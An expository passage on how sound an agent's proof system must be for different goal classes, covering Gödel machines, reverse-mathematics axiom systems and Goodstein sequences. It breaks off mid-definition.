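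Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, sort such goals into four classes by how often something good has to occur: always (safety), at least once (guarantee), infinitely often (recurrence), or continuously from some point on (persistence). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) uses the same classes for the objectives of agents that learn from rewards.

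| Goal | Class | Form | What the base theory needs | A theory that is too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system never enters the bad state | Safety | Π1 | Consistency | Any inconsistent theory |
| The agent finishes the task at some time | Guarantee | Σ1 | Σ1-soundness | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | Recurrence | Π2 | Σ1-soundness | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| From some time on, the system stays stable | Persistence | Σ2 | Σ2-soundness | PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" |

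Answering every request needs no more soundness than finishing a single task. Suppose a theory proves that every request gets an answer, but request 12 never does. The theory then also proves that request 12 gets an answer, which is a false existence claim, so the theory is not Σ1-sound.

Stability goals need more than consistency, and even Σ1-soundness is not enough. The theory PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" is Σ1-sound, but it has the false axiom that a certain program W runs forever on some input. Imagine a machine that runs W on input 0 until it halts, flashes a warning light, goes on to input 1, and so on. An agent wants the light to stop flashing for good, and looks for a proof that it will if the agent leaves the machine alone. The theory proves this, because it proves that the machine gets stuck at the first input on which W runs forever. In fact W halts on every input, so the light keeps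 flashing forever. The same theory would never mislead an agent whose goal has the form Π1, Σ1 or Π2.

Specifications often combine several goals. Manna and Pnueli show that any combination of safety and guarantee goals using "and", "or" and "not" is a recurrence goal, so Σ1-soundness is enough for a goal such as "either the pressure never exceeds the limit or the alarm sounds". Combinations of recurrence and persistence goals, such as "if requests keep coming, answers keep coming", are at most Π3, so Σ2-soundness is enough for them.

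Chance can also raise the level of a goal. *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) studies programs that toss coins. The claim that such a program halts with probability 1 is Π2, whereas the claim that an ordinary program halts is Σ1. Despite this difference, both need only Σ1-soundness. The claim that the program's expected running time is finite is Σ2, and the claim that it is finite for every input is Π3. An agent with either of these goals needs a Σ2-sound theory.

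### Safety, liveness and finite tests

Program verification also uses an older, coarser division of properties, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Manna and Pnueli compare safety to partial correctness, which means that a program gives no wrong answer if it halts. They compare liveness to total correctness, which also requires the program to halt.

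Every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the goal "the valve stays shut until the tank fills up", if it requires that the tank does fill up, combines "the valve does not open before the tank is full" with "the tank is full at some time". A designer who can vouch only for a theory's consistency can rely on its theorem that the valve does not open early, but not on its theorem that the tank fills up. How much more soundness the designer needs depends on the kind of liveness property, such as guarantee, recurrence or persistence.

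*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies what a monitor can establish by watching a finite part of an infinite run, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A monitor checking that a system never enters a bad state can stop and answer "no" as soon as the system enters one. A monitor checking that the system eventually reaches a good state can stop and answer "yes" once it does, but can never answer "no" merely because the system has not reached one yet.

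A consistent theory may prove a false claim, but only if no finite run would refute it.

Some goals that sound like safety goals need more than consistency. For example, "the agent never hands over a program that runs forever" forbids a bad event, but no mechanical check can recognise the event when it happens. The goal means "every program the agent hands over halts", which is a Π2 statement.

Consistency is also not enough if the theory describes the environment with axioms that may be wrong, rather than with the program that runs it. For example, an axiom that a certain bridge never collapses doesn't contradict arithmetic, so adding it to PA gives a consistent theory even if the bridge collapses tomorrow.

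### Comparing discounted utilities

The suggester-verifier has no single goal sentence G. It needs a proof that an action is at least as good as its fallback, and such a comparison can also rest on a false existence claim. Fallenstein and Soares describe a class of comparisons that avoids this problem. They split an action's expected utility into the amounts the agent receives at future times t = 0, 1, 2, …, each between 0 and 1, and multiply the amount at time t by a discount factor γ(t). The discount factors have a finite sum c, so the distant future counts for little.

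Write A(m) for the discounted total that action a yields up to time m, B(n) for the discounted total that the fallback yields up to time n, and R(m) for the sum of all discount factors after time m. Action a is at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for all m and n,

A(m) + R(m) ≥ B(n).

The left side is the highest total that action a could achieve, given what it yields up to time m. The right side is what the fallback has secured by time n. If a is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality holds for every m and n. If a is worse, we can find an m and an n for which it fails by computing far enough ahead.

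R(m) is an infinite sum, but it equals c minus the sum of the discount factors up to time m. If the utilities, the discount factors and c are all rational and computable, an algorithm can decide whether the inequality holds for any particular m and n. The comparison is then a universal claim, so a consistent theory proves it only if it is true.

With discounting, the waiting agent would stop waiting. Suppose it values a payoff of 10 on day t at 10 × 0.9^t. From day 7 onwards, this is less than the 5 it could take immediately. PA + ¬Con(PA) still proves that the program halts on some day, but it also proves, by calculation, that the program does not halt before day 7. It therefore proves that waiting is worth less than 5, so the agent takes the 5.

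### When "strictly better" is wrong

An agent might instead require a proof that an action a is strictly better than an alternative b. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that for computable real-valued functions, "f is at most g" is a universal claim and "f is greater than g" is an existence claim. If one computable number is greater than another, calculating both to some finite precision reveals the difference, and that precision is the witness for the existence claim. A consistent theory can prove false existence claims, so it can prove that a is strictly better than b when it is not.

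With discounted, computable utilities, this error does not lower the agent's utility. A theory that proves that a is strictly better than b also proves that a is at least as good as b. The weaker statement is a universal claim, so it is true if the theory is consistent. The theorem that a is strictly better can then be false only if the two utilities are equal, in which case the agent does as well with a as with b.

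Such errors do occur. Suppose that a yields the same as b plus a bonus. The bonus is (1/2)^n if the search for a contradiction in PA succeeds at step n, and 0 if it never succeeds. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the bonus is positive, so an agent that uses this theory switches from b to a. But the bonus is 0, so the agent gets exactly what b would have given it.

A designer who wants a real improvement can require a margin. The claim "a is better than b by at least 0.01" is again universal, so a consistent theory proves it only if it is true.

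Leike and Hutter meet the same difficulty with ties when they ask how hard it is to compute an optimal policy. It is hard to determine that two actions are equally good, even though choosing between them is easy once that is known. In a computable environment, a program can find a policy that comes within any given margin of the optimum. For an exactly optimal policy, they establish only that it is limit computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though it may never be clear that they have settled.

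### Undiscounted and uncomputable utilities

Without discounting, the sum R(m) of the remaining weights is infinite, so a large payoff remains possible after any run of poor results. Kaminski and Katoen analyse a case of this kind, the expected final value of a non-negative variable in a program that tosses coins. Longer and longer calculations approach the expected value from below, so "the expected value is greater than q" is an existence claim. But no calculation puts an upper limit on how much is still to be added. "The expected value is less than q" is Σ2 and "the expected value equals q" is Π2, and they prove that neither has a simpler form in general.

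For two actions with values of this kind, "a is at least as good as b" means that every rational number below b's value is also below a's value. This is a Π2 claim, so the agent needs a Σ1-sound theory. The result about ties also moves up a level. If a Σ1-sound theory proves "a is strictly better than b" and this is false, the two values are equal.

A version of Leike and Hutter's observation about comparisons also holds for utilities that no program computes but that are limit-computable. For these utilities, "at least as good" is Π2 and "strictly better" is Σ2, so Σ1-soundness is again enough to ensure that the agent never switches to something worse.

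The requirement is higher for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that learns from rewards and considers every environment in a very large class. These environments are semicomputable: a program can approximate their probabilities from below, but not necessarily bound the error. Under Hutter's original definition of value, Leike and Hutter's bounds imply that comparing two actions is at most a Π3 claim, for which Σ2-soundness is enough. Leike and Hutter also show that a different definition of value gives a near-optimal version of AIXI that is limit computable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds value functions that a program can approximate from below when rewards are never negative. Comparing two of these values is a Π2 claim, as it is for Kaminski and Katoen's expected values.

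The discounting result requires the theory to define the utility at each time by a program that calculates it. It is not enough for some program to output the right utilities. For example, the undiscounted utility of waiting for a contradiction in PA is 0, so a program that prints 0 computes it. But PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the utility is positive, because the theory defines it by whether the search for a contradiction ever succeeds. The original suggester-verifier may not meet the requirement, because it uses a set-theoretic definition of expected utility.

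### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now yields higher utility than keeping the present code. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the replacement program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

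Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any such rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. The present code would go on searching if it were kept, so the utility of keeping it already accounts for every rewrite it might find later. A proof that switching is better than keeping the code therefore also proves that switching is better than waiting.

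The theorem covers any utility function that the machine's language can express and assumes only "consistency of the underlying formal system". But the conclusion follows only if the inequality the machine proved is true. The theorem therefore requires soundness, at least for inequalities of this kind, and consistency does not always guarantee it.

The waiting example is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. In it, the machine has true axioms plus the false axiom that those true axioms are inconsistent. Its present code collects the 5 at once, while the replacement waits for the search to succeed. The full set of axioms is consistent, but the machine proves that the replacement yields 10, switches to it and gets nothing.

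Schmidhuber may have assumed that the axioms are true, since the paper presents them as standard mathematics and accurate descriptions of the machine and its world. If they are true, the theorem holds, but it holds because the system is sound, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

How much soundness the machine needs depends on its utility function. In the table, the environment is a known program, possibly with known probabilities, except where noted.

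| Utility function | "At least as good" is reliable if the axioms are | "Strictly better" is reliable if the axioms are |
|---|---|---|
| Computable, with a known finite lifetime | Consistent | Consistent |
| Computable and discounted, with no end | Consistent | Σ1-sound |
| Undiscounted sum of non-negative rewards, with no end | Σ1-sound | Σ2-sound |
| Discounted, in a limit-computable environment | Σ1-sound | Σ2-sound |
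| Any function definable in arithmetic | Sound | Sound |

Schmidhuber's typical utility function is an undiscounted sum of rewards over the machine's lifetime. If the machine knows its lifetime in advance and the environment is computable, both utilities are results of finite calculations, and the theorem is correct as stated. The paper also allows unknown lifetimes and limit-computable environments, for which consistency is not always enough.

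The machine can also record its observations as new theorems, which makes even consistency harder to secure. If it observes an exception to an axiom about the environment, the observation contradicts the axioms, and the machine can then prove that any rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber points out that predictions with a probability below 1 need not contradict observations that fail to match them. Axioms about probabilities therefore avoid one source of contradictions, but they can be badly wrong while the system stays consistent.

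Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the machine, which rewrites itself when it proves that the rewrite is at least as good as keeping the present code. For computable, discounted utilities, consistent axioms are enough to make these rewrites safe. Requiring a proof that the rewrite is strictly better adds no protection, because if the axioms are merely consistent, even that proof guarantees only that the rewrite is no worse.

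The strict requirement can also block useful rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot prove its axioms consistent. If the axioms were inconsistent, the current code might later verify any rewrite, including an optimal one. The machine cannot rule this out, so they conclude that it cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than keeping its current code.

Their conclusion does not hold in every environment. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its current code is still running a long preparation that earns nothing. If the machine has a known finite lifetime, it can prove that starting to press now is strictly better, because no later rewrite can recover the presses it has missed.

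## Finding the weakest axioms that prove what the agent needs

After settling how sound the base theory must be, a designer must still decide how much it should prove. Most textbooks tacitly assume ZFC, which is usually far stronger than their theorems need. Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman founded in the 1970s, looks for the weakest axioms that prove a given theorem. A designer can use its results to adopt only the axioms needed for a particular theorem, such as Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, instead of all of ZFC.

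### Deriving axioms from theorems

An ordinary proof shows that certain axioms are enough for a theorem. To show that they are also necessary, logicians assume the theorem and derive the axioms from it, a step they call a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Reverse Mathematics* illustrates this with geometry. Given Euclid's other postulates, the parallel postulate and the Pythagorean theorem imply each other, so anyone who wants the theorem has to accept the parallel postulate too.

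Both derivations take place in a fixed background theory. This theory has to be weak, because a theory that proves two statements also proves that they are equivalent, which makes the equivalence trivial. *Relating the Computational and Logical Difficulty of Solving ODEs* (2026) gives this as the reason that calling one theorem "stronger" than another makes sense only over a weak theory.

Most reverse mathematics uses the language of second-order arithmetic, which has variables only for natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, so other objects must be coded as one or the other. A rational number is a pair of integers, and a single natural number can code the pair. A real number is an infinite sequence of rationals q₀, q₁, q₂, … in which every term after qₘ lies within 2⁻ᵐ of qₘ, and a set of numbers can code the whole sequence. The systems differ mostly in their axioms about which sets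 exist.

### Five systems

Simpson (2006), in *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, the standard textbook, sorts a large part of mathematics into five systems.

The weakest of them, RCA0, is the usual background theory. It contains the basic axioms for addition and multiplication, induction for Σ1 formulas only, and an axiom called recursive comprehension, under which any set that a program can compute from given sets also exists. These axioms are enough to prove the intermediate value theorem and Picard's theorem that a differential equation has exactly one solution from a given starting point if its right-hand side meets a Lipschitz condition (a limit on how sharply it varies).

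WKL0 adds weak König's lemma, the principle that every infinite tree has an infinite path. A tree here is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every initial part of each of its strings. For some infinite trees, no program can compute an infinite path, even though a program can decide which strings belong to the tree. For example, a string of length n can mark each of the first n sentences of arithmetic true or false. The string belongs to the tree if no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction from PA and these markings. An infinite path through this tree consistently marks every sentence of arithmetic true or false, and no program computes such a path.

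Over RCA0, weak König's lemma is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous function from an n-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The lemma is also equivalent to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent theory has a model.

ACA0 has a stronger axiom, arithmetical comprehension. It guarantees the existence of every set definable by a formula that quantifies only over numbers, such as the set of all programs that halt. Arithmetical comprehension is equivalent to the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers converges.

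Under ATR0, such definitions can be repeated along any countable well-ordering (an ordering without infinite descents), so the repetition can continue beyond all the finite stages. ATR0 is equivalent to open determinacy, the theorem that one of the two players has a winning strategy in every open game. In an open game, the players take turns choosing numbers forever. The first player wins if the choices so far ever form one of a given collection of finite sequences, and the second player wins otherwise.

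The strongest of the five, Π11-CA0, also allows definitions of the form "for every set X, …", where the rest of the formula quantifies only over numbers. It is equivalent to determinacy for games in which the first player must bring about one event and avoid another forever, such as reaching a target without ever setting off an alarm.

### Convergence and the halting problem

The proof that ACA0 is equivalent to the convergence of bounded increasing sequences is short enough to give in both directions. The sequences here have rational terms, which keeps the first direction simple.

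Assume arithmetical comprehension, and let c₀ ≤ c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … be rational numbers between 0 and 2. For each n, let qₙ be the largest multiple of 2⁻ⁿ that is less than or equal to some term of the sequence. The condition "some term is at least m/2ⁿ" quantifies only over numbers, so arithmetical comprehension gives the set of all pairs (m, n) that satisfy it, and a program can compute every qₙ from this set. Every term is less than qₙ + 2⁻ⁿ, so all later approximations stay within 2⁻ⁿ of qₙ. The sequence of approximations is therefore a real number, and the terms cₖ converge to it.

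To prove the reversal, we work in RCA0 and assume that every bounded increasing sequence converges. We number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and let cₖ be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over the programs n < k that halt within k steps. This sequence is computable, so RCA0 proves that it exists. It increases and never exceeds 2, so by assumption it has a limit c.

The limit lets us decide whether program n halts. We compute terms until c − cₖ is less than 2⁻ⁿ, then check whether program n has contributed to cₖ. If it hasn't, it never will, because its contribution would raise the sum by 2⁻ⁿ and take it past c. The set of programs that halt is therefore computable from c, so it exists by recursive comprehension. We can use it to answer every question of the form "does some number pass this check?" For formulas with more quantifiers, we repeat the argument with programs that can consult the sets already obtained.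 Each round removes one quantifier, and arithmetical comprehension follows.

Ernst Specker published a sequence of this kind in 1949. Eastaugh (2026) explains in *From foundations to applications* that many reversals have the same structure. They start with a computable object, apply the theorem to get something that no program can compute, and extract a set from that.

### Why the ranking is not a scale of risk

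The five systems differ in which sets their axioms require to exist. An agent whose goal is a sentence of arithmetic is at risk only from false arithmetical theorems, and some of the stronger systems pose no more of that risk than weaker ones.

WKL0 proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as RCA0, so it is called a conservative extension of RCA0 for arithmetical sentences. Leo Harrington showed that any countable model of RCA0 can be turned into a model of WKL0 by adding suitable sets without changing the numbers. Suppose RCA0 does not prove an arithmetical sentence φ. Then RCA0 has a countable model in which φ is false. Since φ is only about numbers, it remains false when sets are added to make a model of WKL0, so WKL0 does not prove φ either.

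Friedman compared WKL0 with an even weaker theory, primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which describes the functions a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes before entering them. He proved that PRA can prove every totality claim that WKL0 can. If WKL0 proves that for every m some n passes a check, one of these functions also takes each m to such an n. Wilfried Sieg later found a primitive recursive procedure that turns a WKL0 proof of a totality claim into a PRA proof.

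For ACA0 the corresponding theory is PA. Take any model of PA and add, as sets, all the collections of numbers that arithmetical formulas define in it. The result satisfies arithmetical comprehension, and its numbers are the same as before. By the same reasoning as for WKL0, ACA0 proves an arithmetical sentence only if PA does. So ACA0 is consistent, Σ1-sound, ω-consistent or sound for arithmetic exactly when PA is, and an agent that already relies on PA can use convergence theorems at no extra arithmetical risk. (In set theory, the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are similarly free of arithmetical risk.)

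ATR0 does add risk, because it proves that ACA0 is consistent, and hence that PA is, which PA cannot prove. Accepting open determinacy therefore means accepting new universal claims, and a designer who trusts only PA has no guarantee that they are true.

| System | An equivalent theorem | Arithmetical sentences it proves |
|---|---|---|
| RCA0 | None | Those of PA with induction for Σ1 formulas only; no totality claim beyond PRA |
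| WKL0 | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | The same as RCA0 |
| ACA0 | Bounded increasing sequences converge | The same as PA |
| ATR0 | Open games are determined | More than PA, including Con(PA) |
| Π11-CA0 | Games with a target and an alarm are determined | More than ATR0, including Con(ATR0) |

An agent's theory usually contains further axioms, for instance about its hardware. If these are arithmetical, adding them to both ACA0 and PA still leaves the two theories proving the same arithmetical sentences. Suppose ACA0 together with such an axiom A proves an arithmetical sentence φ. Then ACA0 alone proves "if A, then φ", which is also arithmetical, so PA proves it, and PA + A proves φ. This holds even if A is false, so ACA0 + ¬Con(PA) proves exactly the same false arithmetical sentences as PA + ¬Con(PA).

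Adding induction to ACA0 is riskier. ACA0 has induction for sets, but not for every formula that mentions sets, and Simpson stresses that most of the conservation theorems depend on such restrictions. With induction for all formulas of its language, the system would prove Con(PA). A designer could easily add the missing induction, thinking it harmless because PA already has induction for every formula of its own language.

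Conservation also justifies trust in one theory only if the other is already trusted. Eastaugh reports John Burgess's related objection to Simpson's view that WKL0 partly realises David Hilbert's programme of justifying infinitary mathematics by finitary means. Someone who accepts only PRA can translate any particular WKL0 proof of a universal claim into PRA and check the result. But to conclude that all universal claims provable in WKL0 are true, they would also have to know that all universal claims provable in PRA are true. This implies that PRA is consistent, which PRA does not prove. The objection limits what a finitist can claim for WKL0, but it matters less to a designer who has independent reasons to believe PRA.

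### From a theorem to a base theory

The classification and the conservation theorems together give a procedure for choosing axioms:

1. State exactly the theorem that the agent's proofs will use.
2. Find the weakest system known to prove it.
3. Check whether the agent needs the theorem itself or only arithmetical sentences that follow from it, and note the form of those sentences.
4. If it needs only the arithmetical sentences, look for the weakest theory that already proves them, and judge the risk by that theory.

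Suppose an agent writes a program that recommends strategies in games. The program takes as input a tolerance ε > 0 and a game with finitely many players and moves and rational payoffs. It tries combinations of rational probabilities for the players' moves, one after another, until it finds one in which no player could gain more than ε by switching to another strategy. The agent releases the program only if it has a proof that the program halts on every input.

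The obvious proof uses John Nash's theorem that every such game has an equilibrium, a combination of probabilities in which no player could gain by switching. One standard proof of Nash's theorem defines a continuous function that shifts each player's probabilities towards more profitable moves. Brouwer's theorem implies that this function has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so some combination of rational probabilities close to the equilibrium meets the tolerance, and the search eventually reaches it.

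The theorem needed is therefore Brouwer's, which has the strength of WKL0. But the agent never uses the fixed point. It acts only on the totality claim "this program halts on every input". By Friedman's result, PRA proves this claim too. A Σ1-sound theory proves only true totality claims, so the designer only has to believe that PRA is Σ1-sound.

A designer who skipped the last two steps would have overestimated the risk. Some textbooks prove Brouwer's theorem by choosing a convergent subsequence of approximate fixed points. The theorem that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence is equivalent to ACA0, so this proof would have suggested that the agent needs PA. A formalisation in set theory would have suggested that it needs ZFC.

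The fourth step doesn't require changing the agent's code. The agent can keep searching for proofs in WKL0, where they may be shorter, while the designer has to justify only PRA.

The first step needs care because small changes in a theorem's wording can change how strong the axioms must be to prove it. Kenneth Arrow's theorem in voting theory states that no voting rule for three or more options meets a short list of fairness conditions unless one voter dictates the outcome. Eastaugh showed in 2025 that PRA proves it. Peter Fishburn had found that non-dictatorial rules exist for infinitely many voters, and Eastaugh showed that Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension. In some societies with computable preferences, no such rule is computable, so a proof that one exists is little help to an agent that has to run it.

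### How much ordinary mathematics needs

Simpson finds that ACA0 proves most theorems of ordinary mathematics, meaning areas such as number theory, calculus and countable algebra that do not depend on abstract set theory. Π11-CA0 proves most of the exceptions, which tend to involve infinite well-orderings. The logician Solomon Feferman argued that the mathematics indispensable to science also fits into ACA0 or a conservative extension of it. The main proposed counterexamples come from physics, where some theories use spaces too large to code by sets of numbers. Feferman replied that the size of these spaces may not matter to the applications, and Eastaugh regards the question as unsettled.

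An agent that models a physical system has particular reason to check which axioms it needs. If its differential equation satisfies the Lipschitz condition, RCA0 proves that a solution exists. If the right-hand side is only continuous, existence follows from Peano's theorem, which is equivalent to weak König's lemma. *Relating the Computational and Logical Difficulty of Solving ODEs* finds natural statements about differential equations at all five levels of axiom strength.

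Friedman conjectured that elementary function arithmetic (EFA) proves every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement concerns only finitary objects. EFA has addition, multiplication and exponentiation, but allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers all range up to a stated bound. It is much weaker than RCA0, which proves EFA consistent. If the conjecture is right, an agent with finitary goals could in principle use most of published number theory while relying on a theory far weaker than PA.

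Fermat's last theorem is the best-known test case. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. This is a simple universal claim, yet Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof appears to rest on axioms beyond ZFC. *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?* (McLarty, 2010) traces the citations. At a crucial point Wiles relies on a paper by Barry Mazur, which relies on work by Alexander Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné, which uses universes. ZFC does not prove that universes exist, because a universe is a set so large that the usual operations of set theory, applied to its members, never lead outside it.

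McLarty distinguishes the axioms that the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses "in fact" from those that the theorem needs "in principle". According to *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023), every number theorist, including Grothendieck, believed that one could avoid universes with enough effort. McLarty estimated that routine rewriting would bring the proof down to sets about seven or eight levels above the natural numbers, but would badly damage its organisation.

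A year later, McLarty (2011) kept the organisation while using axioms much weaker than ZFC. *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic* rebuilds Grothendieck's general tools in a theory of numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on up to any fixed finite level. This is the weakest theory that can support the tools in their general form, so a proof from weaker axioms has to use more specific tools.

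Angus Macintyre proposed a programme for proving Fermat's Last Theorem in PA. Wiles's proof uses real, complex and p-adic numbers, which are infinite objects built from the integers or rationals by taking limits. Macintyre proposes replacing them with finite approximations that PA can describe. Known results supply some of these approximations, but others need explicit numerical bounds that were still missing when McLarty described the plan. McLarty expected the plan to require serious new work in arithmetic. In a 2019 discussion on the foundations of mathematics mailing list, *query about proving Fermat's last theorem in first-order PA*, McLarty said the difficulty lay in basic parts of modern number theory and thought nobody was yet near the details specific to Wiles's argument.

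The conjecture that EFA is enough is further from proof. McLarty knew of no strategy for it except to complete Macintyre's programme and continue from there. There is some evidence from particular exponents. *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics* (2016) cites a proof by Stuart Smith that a theory weaker than EFA proves the cases n = 4, 6 and 10. It also cites a result that another weak theory does not prove the case n = 3.

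For an agent, the gap between "in fact" and "in principle" matters less than it may seem. Fermat's last theorem is a universal claim, so it is true if any consistent theory containing PA proves it. An agent that followed the published proof would need to assume that ZFC with a universe is consistent. After McLarty's reduction, it needs only the consistency of finite order arithmetic, which ZFC proves. Completing Macintyre's programme would reduce the assumption to the consistency of PA. These reductions affect only how much the designer has to believe, not the theorem or what the agent does with it.

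### Instances that are easier than the theorem

Reverse mathematics ranks general theorems, and a reversal uses the hardest instances. An agent may never meet one of these.

The reversal for Brouwer's theorem implies that some computable function on a square has no computable fixed point. But each function that arises from a game with rational payoffs has a fixed point whose coordinates are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients), and a program can compute those.

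Open determinacy allows a larger reduction in axiom strength. Suppose an attacker tries to force a system into a bad state and a defender tries to keep it out forever, and each has only finitely many moves at every turn. Let W be the set of positions from which the attacker can force the bad state within some fixed number of moves. If the game starts in W, the attacker can win. If it starts outside W, the defender always has a move that stays outside. Otherwise, every move would lead to a position in W with its own bound on the number of moves the attacker needs. The largest of these finitely many bounds, plus one, would then be a bound for the current position, so that position would be in W too. The attacker can't move into W from outside either, so the defender can hold out forever. A formula that quantifies only over numbers defines W, so ACA0 is enough for this argument, and PA already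 proves every arithmetical sentence that ACA0 proves.

With infinitely many moves available, the bounds may have no maximum. The proof then has to rank positions by infinite well-orderings, which requires ATR0. An agent with finitely many options never plays such games, so a designer who looked up open determinacy and adopted ATR0 would be assuming more than the agent needs.

How many times a proof applies the theorem also matters. The reversal for convergent sequences applies it again for each additional quantifier. Freund, Pischke and Uftring, in *Avoiding Logical Strength in Real Analysis*, cite a result by Ulrich Kohlenbach that single applications of the theorem, to a sequence fixed in advance, prove no Π3 sentence that PRA does not already prove. So an agent that takes one limit in a proof may need axioms far weaker than PA.

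### Codes and theorems outside the five systems

The axioms a theorem needs can also depend on how the language codes its objects. Freund and colleagues drop the requirement that a real number come with a known rate of convergence, so any sequence of rationals whose terms eventually stay arbitrarily close together counts as a real. A bounded increasing sequence of rationals then codes its own limit, and RCA0 proves that bounded increasing sequences of reals converge. The reversal fails because the code no longer specifies how far to compute before cₖ is within 2⁻ⁿ of the limit, so it can't be used to decide which programs halt.

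The axioms needed for other theorems change too. The existence of convergent subsequences drops from ACA0 to a principle that proves no new Π3 sentences when added to RCA0. The intermediate value theorem, however, is no longer provable in RCA0. Freund and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of sequences is open to challenge, and some constructions, such as repeatedly applying an arbitrary continuous function to a point, still require arithmetical comprehension. An agent that has to compute with a limit needs the rate of convergence. If an agent uses the limit only to reach an arithmetical conclusion, a code without the rate may permit weaker axioms.

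*Coding is non-robust* (2026) similarly argues that the standard code for open sets hardly seems optimal. This criticism does not undermine the five systems themselves. The paper quotes Antonio Montalbán, who holds that they are robust, meaning that small changes to their axioms yield equivalent systems, and that they cover the great majority of classical theorems, though nobody can clearly explain why.

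Many theorems, however, are not equivalent to any of the five systems. Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if every pair of natural numbers is given one of finitely many colours, there is an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour. ACA0 proves this theorem but is strictly stronger than it, and WKL0 does not prove it. The version for triples is equivalent to ACA0. Research on such combinatorial principles continues, for example in *The reverse mathematics of bounded Ramsey's theorem for pairs* (2025) and *The reverse mathematics of the Ordered Variable Word theorem* (2026).

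A theorem that is not equivalent to any of the five systems can still have a known level of risk. Any system that proves the theorem gives the designer an upper bound on that risk. For example, ACA0 proves Ramsey's theorem for pairs, so every arithmetical consequence that ACA0 derives from it is a theorem of PA. A conservation result for the theorem itself may lower the bound, as with the principle that Freund and colleagues found behind convergent subsequences.

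## What an agent loses with axioms that are too weak

A designer who looks for the weakest sufficient axioms can end up with axioms that are too weak. An agent with a sound but weak theory doesn't act on falsehoods, but it fails to find the proof it needs to take a better action and takes its fallback action instead. The proof may not exist in the theory, or it may be too long to find. An agent may also reject a safe action because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent.

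### Programs that always halt, though PA cannot prove it

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described number sequences that seem to grow forever but always reach 0. To form one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents the same way, and so on. This is the number's hereditary base 2 notation. *A walk with Goodstein* (Fernández-Duque and Weiermann, 2020) gives the example 22 = 2^(2^2) + 2^2 + 2. Next, replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in hereditary base 3, replace every 3 with 4, and subtract 1 again. Continue this way, raising the base by 1 each time, until the sequence reaches 0.

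The sequence from 4 begins as follows.

| Base | Value | Hereditary notation | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7^2 + 7 + 4 | ω^2·2 + ω + 4 |

The terms keep rising for a very long time, and the sequence reaches 0 only after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

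The last column shows why the sequence ends. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, and eventually ω·2, ω^2 and ω^ω. Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, because ω replaces the base in both cases, but subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the number sequence must reach 0. All the ordinals in such proofs lie below ε0, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

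For any particular m, "the sequence from m ends" is a true existence claim, so PA proves it. "Every Goodstein sequence ends" is a totality claim, and Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, derives this from Gentzen's work from the 1930s. Gentzen showed, using reasoning that can be formalized in PRA, that PA is consistent if no program of a simple kind produces an infinite descent through the ordinals below ε0. By Gödel's second theorem, PA therefore cannot rule out such descents. Rathjen shows how to slow down any such descent so that a corresponding Goodstein sequence never ends. A proof in PA that every Goodstein sequence ends would therefore rule out these descents, which PA cannot do.

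Another explanation looks at how fast functions grow. A function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves, for some program that computes it, that the program halts on every input. Cheng (2024), in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, states a theorem of Stanley Wainer that sets a limit for PA. It uses a ladder of functions H_α, one for each ordinal α up to ε0:

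- H_0(n) = n.
- H_{α+1}(n) = H_α(n + 1).
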